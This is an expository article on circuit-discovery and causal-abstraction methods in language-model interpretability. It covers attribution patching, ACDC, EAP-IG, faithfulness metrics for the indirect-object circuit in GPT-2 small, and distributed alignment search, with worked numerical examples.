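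Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* divides up the MLPs differently and gets somewhat different results. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to approximate the MLPs with a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Several of the strongest features promote large numbers, as expected, but one of these favours years above about 60 almost regardless of the start year. Another affects the answer only for start years from 6 to 14. The researchers selected features using a single prompt, with the start year 1711, so they may have missed features that matter for other years.

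### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Activation patching needs a forward pass for every component or edge it tests, where a forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once:

m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here m is the measure of the output, a is a component's output on the clean prompt, and a′ is its output on the corrupted prompt. The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes with each number in a. A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives this rate for every component. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

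In the earlier ablation example, a neuron added max(0, v − 3) to the logit difference. Suppose v is 6 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one. The gradient at 6 is 1, so attribution patching predicts a change of (2 − 6) · 1 = −4. The real change is −3, because the neuron adds nothing once v falls below 3. If v were 4 on the corrupted prompt, the estimate of −2 would be exact.

The error can be far larger when a component is saturated, meaning that small changes to its input hardly affect its output. Suppose a head divides its attention between the start year and one other token, and adds five times its attention weight on the year to the logit difference. If s is the year's attention score minus the other token's, that weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

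If s is 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, the weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.119 and the logit difference falls by 4.40. But the gradient at s = 8 is 0.0017, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.017. A search that relied on this estimate would discard an important head.

*AtP* (2024) fixes this failure by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after them. This gives the right answer in the example because the logit difference depends linearly on the weight. The paper also addresses a second failure, in which a component helps by one route and harms by another, so that the two effects nearly cancel in the gradient. Randomly dropping parts of the backward pass disrupts this cancellation. Some components may still be missed, so the paper recommends patching random groups of the discarded ones to estimate how large the remaining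 errors could be.

Attribution patching fails if the metric m is the KL divergence from the clean run. This divergence is never negative and is zero on the clean run, so the clean run is at a minimum and every gradient there is zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, therefore used metrics such as the logit difference.

### Automating the search

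ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) automates the kind of backward search that Hanna and colleagues did by hand. As *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes it, the algorithm starts with the whole graph and works backward from the output. It replaces the value on one incoming edge with a corrupted value, runs the model, and permanently removes the edge if the measure changes by less than a chosen threshold. After testing every edge into a component, it moves back to the components that still feed into that one.

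ACDC takes one forward pass for each edge it tests. Because it doesn't restore edges it has removed, its result can depend on the order of the tests. If two edges form an OR gate, the algorithm can remove whichever it tests first, but must then keep the other. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that repeated ACDC runs on the same copying task returned different circuits that worked equally well. Two researchers who find different circuits for a behaviour may therefore have found the same mechanism.

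Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces these repeated tests with the gradient estimate. Syed and colleagues give the edge from component u to component v the score

(a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∂m/∂xᵥ

where xᵥ is the input that v reads. They then keep the edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign. On two of three tasks, EAP matched circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did. This was not because its estimates were accurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates correlated only weakly with the results of real patching (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice too large. A search can tolerate such errors as long as the important edges still come out near the top. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on the rest.

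EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) reduces the problem of saturation by averaging gradients from several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. It mixes the two prompts' input vectors in different proportions and computes the gradients for each mixture. With n steps, the score becomes

(a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · (1/n) Σₖ ∂m/∂xᵥ at step k

Suppose that five steps give s the values 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the saturated head. The average gradient is then 0.375, and the predicted change is −3.75, fairly close to the real −4.40. Two steps, with s at 3 and 8, would predict only −1.14, and using one step is the same as EAP.

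*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. Two steps gave a poor circuit for Greater-Than, while three or more gave good circuits on all three tasks in the comparison. The paper uses five to be safe. EAP-IG selects circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour well, but its scores are still not accurate estimates of patching's effects.

| Method | Passes per pair of prompts in GPT-2 small |
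|---|---|
| Activation patching, every component | 158 forward |
| Activation patching, every edge | about 32,000 forward |
| ACDC | up to about 32,000 forward |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 5 forward, 5 backward |

More computation doesn't guarantee a better circuit. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that patching every edge exactly did not always beat EAP. They suggest this may be because exact patching took so much computation that they had to use fewer prompts, and because the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many. For example, when either input to an OR gate is enough to produce a behaviour, removing just one has little effect. A ranking by individual effect can therefore put both inputs at the bottom, even though removing both breaks the behaviour.

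### What the 2026 tools add

The basic choice of method has changed little since 2024. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) put thirteen search algorithms into one software library and recommend EAP-IG as the default. Six of the algorithms have been tested on four families of language models, while the other seven have so far worked only on GPT-2 and a single task.

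EAP-GP, one of the newer algorithms in the library, chooses its intermediate points by following the model's gradients instead of a straight line. This can help where the straight line passes through saturated regions, but it takes about twice as much compute as EAP-IG. Two other newer algorithms, IBCircuit and CD-T, need no corrupted prompts, so they are useful for data with no obvious corrupted version, such as a collection of real questions. IBCircuit learns which components it can suppress while preserving the model's performance. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the network.

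*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) estimates every head's effect by attribution patching, then calculates a reliability score to flag doubtful gradient estimates. It corrects only the flagged estimates, using a second-order term that accounts for how the gradient changes. This correction should work well when the effect curves gently. It would do little for the saturated head above, where adding the second-order term at the clean value moves the estimate only from −0.017 to −0.10. For a head like that, the flag is more useful than the correction, because the researcher then knows to run the real intervention.

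*MechRL* tries to make the search reusable across behaviours. It trains a policy, a network that decides which edges to remove next, on twelve variants of three behaviours, including Greater-Than. The policy is rewarded for finding small circuits that still reproduce the model's output. Without further training, it found reasonably faithful circuits for seven other behaviours, with between 480 and 1,175 edges each. The policy doesn't yet match a separate search for each behaviour on circuit size or efficiency. It also starts from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest, so it cannot recover an important edge that EAP-IG ranks lower.

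## How a circuit is scored, and what the scores miss

A search returns a set of components and connections, and researchers then judge whether it is the right set. They usually ablate everything else and measure how much of the behaviour remains. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three criteria for this judgement and applied them to a circuit they found in GPT-2 small.

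### The circuit for indirect objects

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", the indirect object. This is the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject ("John") 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. A simple algorithm would solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

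Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads carry out this algorithm. They found most of these heads by path patching backwards from the logits, using corrupted prompts that contain three unrelated names. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went", the word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
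| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal where it is |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The second "John" | Attend to "went" and send the same kind of signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The last word, "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
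| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | The last word | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | The last word | Mostly take over if the name movers fail |

The previous-token heads mark "went" as following "John". At the second "John", the induction heads use this mark to find "went", while the duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Both groups write information about where the name occurred before into the residual stream. The S-inhibition heads carry this information to the last word, where it changes the name movers' queries. A query is a vector that a head computes at the position it writes to, and the head attends most to the positions whose keys match it. The changed queries match "John" poorly, so the name movers attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it.

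Each class of heads has its own evidence. To test whether the name movers copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at 1,000 names by each head's weights. For the name movers, the name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The most informative experiment tested whether the S-inhibition heads make the name movers avoid the name "John" or the position where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues overwrote the heads' outputs with values from altered prompts, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the subject is still "John", but "John" first occurs where "Mary" stands in the original. The model should still output "Mary" if the heads pass on the name, but "John" if they pass on the position, because the name movers would then avoid "Mary".

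| Repeated name in the altered prompt | Logit difference, same place | Logit difference, other place |
|---|---|---|
| The original subject | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The original indirect object | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The heads pass on both, but the place matters more. Wang and colleagues summarise the six results as 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 if the place is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The formula's average error is about 7% of the original logit difference. Because it summarises these same six results, the close fit does not show that it would predict new ones.

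The account also has gaps. Wang and colleagues did not work out why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and they did not analyze what the MLPs do. The model still did well with any one MLP removed, except the first, but it could not do the task with all the later ones removed. So the 26 heads depend on MLPs whose role in the task nobody had explained.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

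Let F(C) be the average logit difference when a circuit C runs with everything outside it ablated, and let M be the full model. For the IOI circuit, the ablated components are the other attention heads, and each outputs its average over prompts with three unrelated names. Wang and colleagues computed these averages separately for each template, so they preserve the sentence's grammar, including the fact that a name should come next, and remove only the information about which name.

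A circuit is faithful if

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. For the IOI circuit the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's 3.56.

Faithfulness can't detect a missing duplicate. Suppose a model has two separate routes, C₁ and C₂, and either alone produces the full logit difference of 3. A researcher who finds only C₁ gets a perfect score, although the model also uses C₂. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both suffer the same damage. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

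|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where the backslash means "without". If K is the whole of C₁, the researcher's circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still scores 3 through C₂. The incompleteness score is 3, as bad as it could be.

Minimality excludes passengers. For every component v in the circuit there should be some set K of other components for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

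is large. The set K is needed because of duplicates. If the circuit contains both routes, removing one part of C₁ changes nothing, and the part looks useless. But once K = C₂ is gone, removing the same part takes the score from 3 to 0.

A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and every incompleteness score was small. They then built subsets one head at a time, always adding the head that raised the score most. Some of these subsets scored as high as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit and the model can therefore behave very differently when the same heads are knocked out of both. The researchers could not explain why, since these subsets mixed heads from several classes.

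Every head passed the minimality test, but the test was easy to pass. The smallest effects were about 1% of the original logit difference, and the researchers could pick the set K that made each head's effect largest.

They also scored a simpler circuit with 13 of the heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers, among others. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, but the tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete. In the one-head-at-a-time search, though, both circuits did about equally badly.

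None of the three formulas has a term for what a head does. If Wang and colleagues had claimed that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the name, the circuit would still have scored 87%, because it would have contained the same heads. The evidence against that claim comes from overwriting the heads' outputs.

### Backup heads and self-repair

To check that they had found every head that copies the name, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the circuit to fail, because other heads changed their output. Some heads that had contributed little now raised the logit of "Mary", and the negative name movers lowered it less. One negative name mover, head 10.7, even began to raise it. Wang and colleagues added eight heads to the circuit as backup name movers, choosing the strongest of the newly important heads that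 had no other role.

They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to work without them. Dropout is unlikely to be the general explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* describes the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without it.

The study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's highest-scoring token, calculated with the logit lens. The ablation effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. On prompts about facts, such as which sport a player plays, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. This is unexpected because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers,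 so its effect should be at least as large.

For example, suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the right answer's logit, a later attention layer adds nothing, and a later MLP subtracts 1, for a total of 2. When the first layer is ablated, the second attention layer adds 2 and the MLP subtracts only 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The first layer's direct effect is 3, but its ablation effect is only 0.5. *The Hydra Effect* found both kinds of compensation. In its examples, a single later attention layer increased its contribution while the others hardly changed, and several MLPs that had been lowering the logit lowered it less.

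Self-repair causes the same trouble as the OR gates described earlier for a search that ablates one component at a time. Measuring direct effects helps, as does ablating likely substitutes together, which the set K in the minimality formula allows. Whether a circuit should include the backup heads depends on what it is supposed to explain. They contribute little in an ordinary run, so a description of how GPT-2 small normally completes these sentences can reasonably leave them out, but they are needed to predict what the model does after damage.

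### The same circuit under different ablations

The figure of 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such number:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to cut nodes, edges or whole paths;
- what value to write in their place;
- whether to ablate at every token position or only some;
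- whether to destroy information in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues rescored the IOI circuit with small changes to the original method. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only when they cut nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score, while cutting edges instead of nodes raised it substantially. The variant that best matches the original claim cuts every edge outside the circuit and follows the circuit's token positions. Its median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit outperformed the full model and so isn't a faithful copy of it. Miller and colleagues think the original researchers might have included different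 edges if they had seen this result.

Cutting edges from a circuit can lower its score. On a copying task, Makou and colleagues compared circuits that kept only the edges their search had selected with circuits that kept every outgoing edge of the same nodes. Keeping every outgoing edge made the circuits up to 85 percentage points more accurate. A circuit that consists of specific edges can therefore score very well in a test that lets its nodes send information anywhere.

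A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average over prompts before or after comparing the circuit with the full model. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so comparing the averages gives the circuit a score of 100%. Comparing them prompt by prompt gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Wang and colleagues compared averages. When Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt first, the IOI circuit scored substantially higher.

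The example also shows that the average score can be perfect even when the match is poor on every prompt. In the IOI data, the middle half of the per-prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. The extreme values come partly from dividing by logit differences close to zero, but the wide middle range is harder to dismiss. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

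Some of these choices are mistakes, such as testing a claim about edges without cutting edges. But there is no single right replacement value, because the choice changes what the circuit has to do. Mean ablation over prompts of the same form preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to supply the right name. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit must also contain whatever makes the model produce a name at all. A score is therefore meaningful only if the researchers state which of these behaviours they tested.

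### Models with known circuits

Nobody can check a circuit found in GPT-2 small against a known correct answer. *Tracr* (2023) avoids this problem with a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. The program specifies what each part of the network does, so researchers can test whether a search method finds those parts.

Miller and colleagues used one of these models to show that knowing a model's program doesn't settle which edges belong in its circuit. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An attention head in its second layer reads directly from the input, but uses only each token's position from there. Positions are the same in every prompt, so if a researcher replaces the value on this edge with its value from another prompt, nothing changes and the edge looks unnecessary. Replacing the value with zero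 removes the positions, and the model fails.

Earlier tests of ACDC and two other search methods had counted this edge as part of the true circuit, which is correct for zero ablation. But the searches had used resampling, so they appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues changed two of the methods to score edges instead of nodes, then compared all three with the correct circuit for resampling. All three recovered it perfectly.

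Compiled weights also don't resemble those of trained networks, so *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits, most of them from Tracr programs. On these models, ACDC found the true circuits about as well as EAP-IG and substantially better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of the model to mask. Each model performs only one task, whereas a language model handles thousands with the same components. Failure on InterpBench is therefore stronger evidence against a method than success is for it.

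### Scoring the search method instead of the circuit

A search method can return circuits of any size, depending on where the researcher sets the threshold, and larger circuits usually score better. In MIB, the 2025 benchmark introduced above, Mueller and colleagues therefore score each method over a range of sizes. For a single circuit they define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

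where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

Values far above 1 also occur. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70m, a very small language model. This is good if the aim is to find components that help produce the answer, but bad if the aim is to explain what the model does, since the circuit must be missing something that holds the model back. Mueller and colleagues use a separate score for each aim:

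CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here Cₖ is the circuit that a method returns when it can keep a proportion k of the edges. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do better on the task. CMD, the circuit-model distance, increases with any departure from the full model, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. If f is 1.4 for half of the circuit sizes and 0.6 for the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.4.

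In practice the benchmark measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. Large circuits get a lot of weight because sizes above 10% make up nine tenths of the range. A method that recovers nothing until it has every edge gets a CMD of 0.5 from the lower half of the range and 0.25 from the upper half, for a total of 0.75, which is the same score that random circuits got for IOI in GPT-2 small.

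The benchmark covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each task has a test set hidden from method developers. The IOI test set contains names and objects that do not occur in the public data. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model with a known IOI circuit, so they could measure how well each method ranks true edges above false ones. The score they used, AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

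| Method | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| EAP with resampling | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, slower variant | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

EAP-IG was the best method overall when Mueller and colleagues took all tasks and both scores into account. But their results for two versions of EAP show that a large advantage in CMD need not come with any advantage in finding the right edges. In GPT-2 small, EAP with resampling scored about ten times better on CMD than EAP with mean ablation, but on the known circuit it was slightly worse at finding the true edges. Mueller and colleagues had expected resampling to do better on CMD, partly because the benchmark also ablates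 by resampling, so the search resembles the test. These results don't show that mean ablation finds better circuits, because the difference on the known circuit is slight and that circuit belongs to a single small model.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

If researchers use faithfulness to choose between circuits, it should at least favour the better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared pairs of circuits with the same number of components, because a larger circuit could score higher just by keeping more of the model.

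They scored every circuit twice. The first score was ordinary faithfulness, measured by KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. The second, which they call Q, was the proportion of the circuit's answers on 100 other prompts that matched the full model's, including its mistakes. For Greater-Than, Q was instead how often the circuit produced a year later than the start year. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score has the lower Q.

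Geng and colleagues ran four search methods 30 times each on four tasks in language models, including IOI and Greater-Than, and compared circuits from the same method and task. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 13.2% of pairs from Edge-SP (a version of subnetwork probing that masks edges), 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. Using the logit difference instead of KL divergence barely changed the overall misranking rate.

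Most of these ranking errors were minor, though some were serious. The misranked circuits differed in Q by an average of only 0.9 to 2 percentage points, depending on the method. On a task with one answer per prompt, Q is calculated from 300 answers, because each of the 100 prompts ran with three different sets of replacement values. A one-point gap is therefore three answers, and chance could easily have decided which circuit scored higher. On Greater-Than, circuits from EAP-IG averaged 99.7%, so their scores barely differed.

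The errors were larger when the ablation was less realistic. Geng and colleagues also made circuits without any search, by swapping some components of published circuits for components outside them. For Greater-Than, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of the resulting pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation, which is slightly worse than chance. The circuits wrongly ranked higher under zero ablation were about 26 percentage points worse on average.

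However, Q also depends on ablation. Geng and colleagues always measured it by resampling everything outside the circuit, whichever ablation they used for faithfulness. Q was therefore bound to agree better with resampling, and part of the rise from 4.4% to 53.4% shows only that zero ablation and resampling give different results. The InterpBench models provide more independent evidence because their circuits are known. In one of them, zero ablation misranked 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered version, with an average loss of 61 percentage points in Q, while resampling misranked 1.1%. Zero ablation is therefore a poor way to choose a circuit in at least some models, even if Q is unreliable.

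Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Ablation replaces the signals that a circuit's components normally receive from the rest of the model. A circuit may then score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements rather than because it contains what the model uses. This can happen even with resampling.

To test the explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs that differed in Q by at least half a percentage point and remained misranked on new prompts. They kept both circuits fixed and restored some of the full model's signals outside them, trying up to 50 selections of signals per pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection made the better circuit rank higher on faithfulness, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring signals at about 5% of the places where outside signals enter was enough.

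The check on new prompts makes it unlikely that these reversals were due to the particular prompts sampled, and the small restorations are fairly good evidence that specific missing signals caused the wrong ranking. Larger restorations are weaker evidence because restoring 80% of the outside signals gives both circuits most of the intact model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a restored signal may supply information the circuit could not have computed. With 50 attempts per pair, one selection of signals might also have helped the better circuit for reasons unrelated to the original error.

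Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that Q compares only answers, not the steps that lead to them. The published IOI circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on 99% of the held-out answers, but that agreement doesn't test what Wang and colleagues claim the circuit's heads pass on.

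## Testing a named step by swapping activations

To test what a component passes on, researchers can swap its value and compare the model's answer with the one their algorithm predicts, as in the lamp example. The theory behind this test, causal abstraction, defines when a simple algorithm accurately simplifies a complicated system such as a neural network. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues used the theory to test claims about language models. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues worked out the full theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2025).

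### Adding three numbers

The 2021 paper illustrates the test with a network that takes three digits and outputs their sum. Suppose researchers claim that the network adds the first two digits, x and y, and then adds the third. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, S = x + y, which they map to a location L in the network, such as a group of neurons.

To test the claim, they patch the activations at L from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. In this setting, activation patching is called an interchange intervention. The researchers also make the corresponding swap in the algorithm, which gives them a specific output to expect. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 7), S becomes 9, the third digit stays 3, and the algorithm outputs 12. Other claims about L imply other outputs:

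| What L holds | Sum after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First digit + second digit | 4 + 5 + 3 | 12 |
| Second digit + third digit | 1 + 5 + 7 | 13 |
| First digit only | 4 + 2 + 3 | 9 |
| All three digits | 4 + 5 + 7 | 16 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |

The choice of source matters. With (4, 5, 6), the first two rows would both give 12.

An output of 12 still doesn't show exactly what L holds, because the output would also be 12 if L held 4 and 5 separately and a later layer added them. This ambiguity matters in a real language model.

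### Two routes to the same result

Causal abstraction requires two procedures to agree. In the first, we intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. In the second, we translate the input and the intervention, and then run the algorithm with them:

τ(N(x; L ← v)) = A(τ(x); S ← τ(v))

Here N(x; L ← v) is the network's run on input x with v written into L, A is the algorithm, and τ is the translation that the mapping provides. In the example, x is (1, 2, 3), v is the activation at L on (4, 5, 7), and τ(v) is 9. If the claim is true, both sides give 12.

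An abstraction is exact only if the equation holds for every input and every intervention that the mapping covers. Three digits have only 1,000 combinations, which make a million pairs of base and source inputs, and a researcher could check them all. A language model has too many possible inputs for that, so researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

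IIA scores should be compared with a baseline. If the algorithm predicts that 60 of 100 swaps will leave the answer unchanged, a location that the network doesn't use still scores 60%. Geiger and colleagues therefore paid particular attention to swaps that should change the answer.

In their later theory, Geiger and colleagues show that an exact abstraction combines three kinds of simplification: leaving out some of the network's variables, merging several variables into one, and treating different values as the same. The theory also covers older methods. Ordinary activation patching, for instance, tests a very simple algorithm in which the input affects one intermediate variable, with no specified meaning, and that variable affects the output.

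### A first test on BERT

For their first language-model test, Geiger and colleagues used BERT, a model from 2018. They trained it further to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and it classified 88.5% of the test pairs correctly. Their proposed algorithm works out the relation between matching words, then between matching phrases, and finally between the whole sentences.

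They tested one step at a time, using a million ordered pairs drawn from 1,000 examples. The match was only partial, so for each step they looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted answer. In BERT, they found a sizable set for almost every step. The sets were much smaller in an older type of network, which classified only 46% of the test pairs correctly.

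These results apply only to the examples in those sets. Geiger and colleagues also used the swap results to choose the sets and the locations, so the successes were not held-out predictions. The comparison with probes is more convincing, because a probe could decode the relation between the sentences' objects from nearly every location tested, while swaps succeeded at only a few.

### Variables spread across neurons

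These swaps replace whole vectors or groups of neurons, so they can fail even when the network does hold the variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network receives p and q, each of which is 0 or 1, and has to report whether both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

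h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1.

Suppose we claim that h₁ holds p. The base input has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source has p = 1 and q = 1. Swapping p in the algorithm gives two 1s, so the answer should be "yes". In the network, h₁ takes the source's value, 0.60, and h₂ keeps the base's value, 0.94. The total is 1.54, so the network outputs "no".

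The claim fails because we chose the wrong axes. Apart from rounding, 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals p, and −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ equals q. We get these combinations by rotating the original axes by 20 degrees. If we swap only along the first rotated axis, the two neurons go from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28). Their total is 1.88, and the network outputs "yes".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation in a trained network:

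1. Choose a location and the number of rotated axes that will stand for the variable.
2. For a base and a source input, calculate what the algorithm would output after the swap.
3. Rotate both activation vectors, copy the chosen coordinates from the source into the base, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's, and repeat with other pairs.

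The network's own weights never change. If a single direction d, a vector of length 1, stands for the variable, the swap changes the base activation b to

b + (d · (s − b)) d

where s is the source activation. Everything at right angles to d keeps its base value. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes the method, some of the rotated axes can also be set aside for activity that has no bearing on the task. The number of axes for each variable is a further choice, and the original method needs a manual search to settle it. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that search with a mask, a set of weights between 0 and 1 that gradient descent adjusts along with the rotation.

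Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and has to decide whether w = x and y = z are both true or both false. The proposed algorithm works out each equality separately and then compares the results. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while the mappings that used whole neurons reached at most 0.73. Guessing would give about 0.5.

### Entailment between words in BERT

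Geiger and colleagues then applied DAS to a version of BERT that they had trained on pairs of sentences that differ by one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. A negation reverses the direction, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not imply "The people are not playing instruments". The proposed algorithm has two variables, one for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, and one for whether the sentences contain a negation.

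They searched the 768-number vector at the position BERT's classifier reads its answer from, and compared this algorithm with two simpler ones. The table gives the IIA with their largest setting, 256 directions per variable.

| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment and negation | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Entailment only | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity of the first word | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

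The perfect score at layer 9 seems to show that BERT has computed by then whether one word entails the other, but the entailment directions also appear to carry the identity of the first word. Geiger and colleagues tested this by keeping those directions fixed and learning a second rotation within them to swap only that identity. The swap reached an IIA of 0.98, which would not be possible if the directions held only a yes or a no.

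So the directions appear to hold the two words themselves. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, just as copying 4 and 5 copies their sum. In the object-comparison network, the same check gave an IIA of about 0.5 for the identity of the first object, which suggests that this network does store the result of the comparison.

A claim can therefore have a perfect IIA and still be wrong about which step the network has reached. The scores, including the 0.98, are also less impressive than they look, because Geiger and colleagues measured them on the same swaps they had used to train the rotation and reported the best of three runs.

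### Dormant pathways

Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until swapping activations along it produces the right output, but there may be several ways to produce that output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the search can find a direction that plays no part in how the network normally works.

The paper illustrates this with a network that outputs the number x it receives. Its three hidden neurons have the values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third neuron carries the number to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

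Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third neuron changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Swapping along the diagonal direction that combines the first two neurons equally gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, also as predicted.

The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so the diagonal has perfect IIA. The first neuron's activation differs between the two inputs, and the swap turns part of this difference into activity in the dormant neuron.

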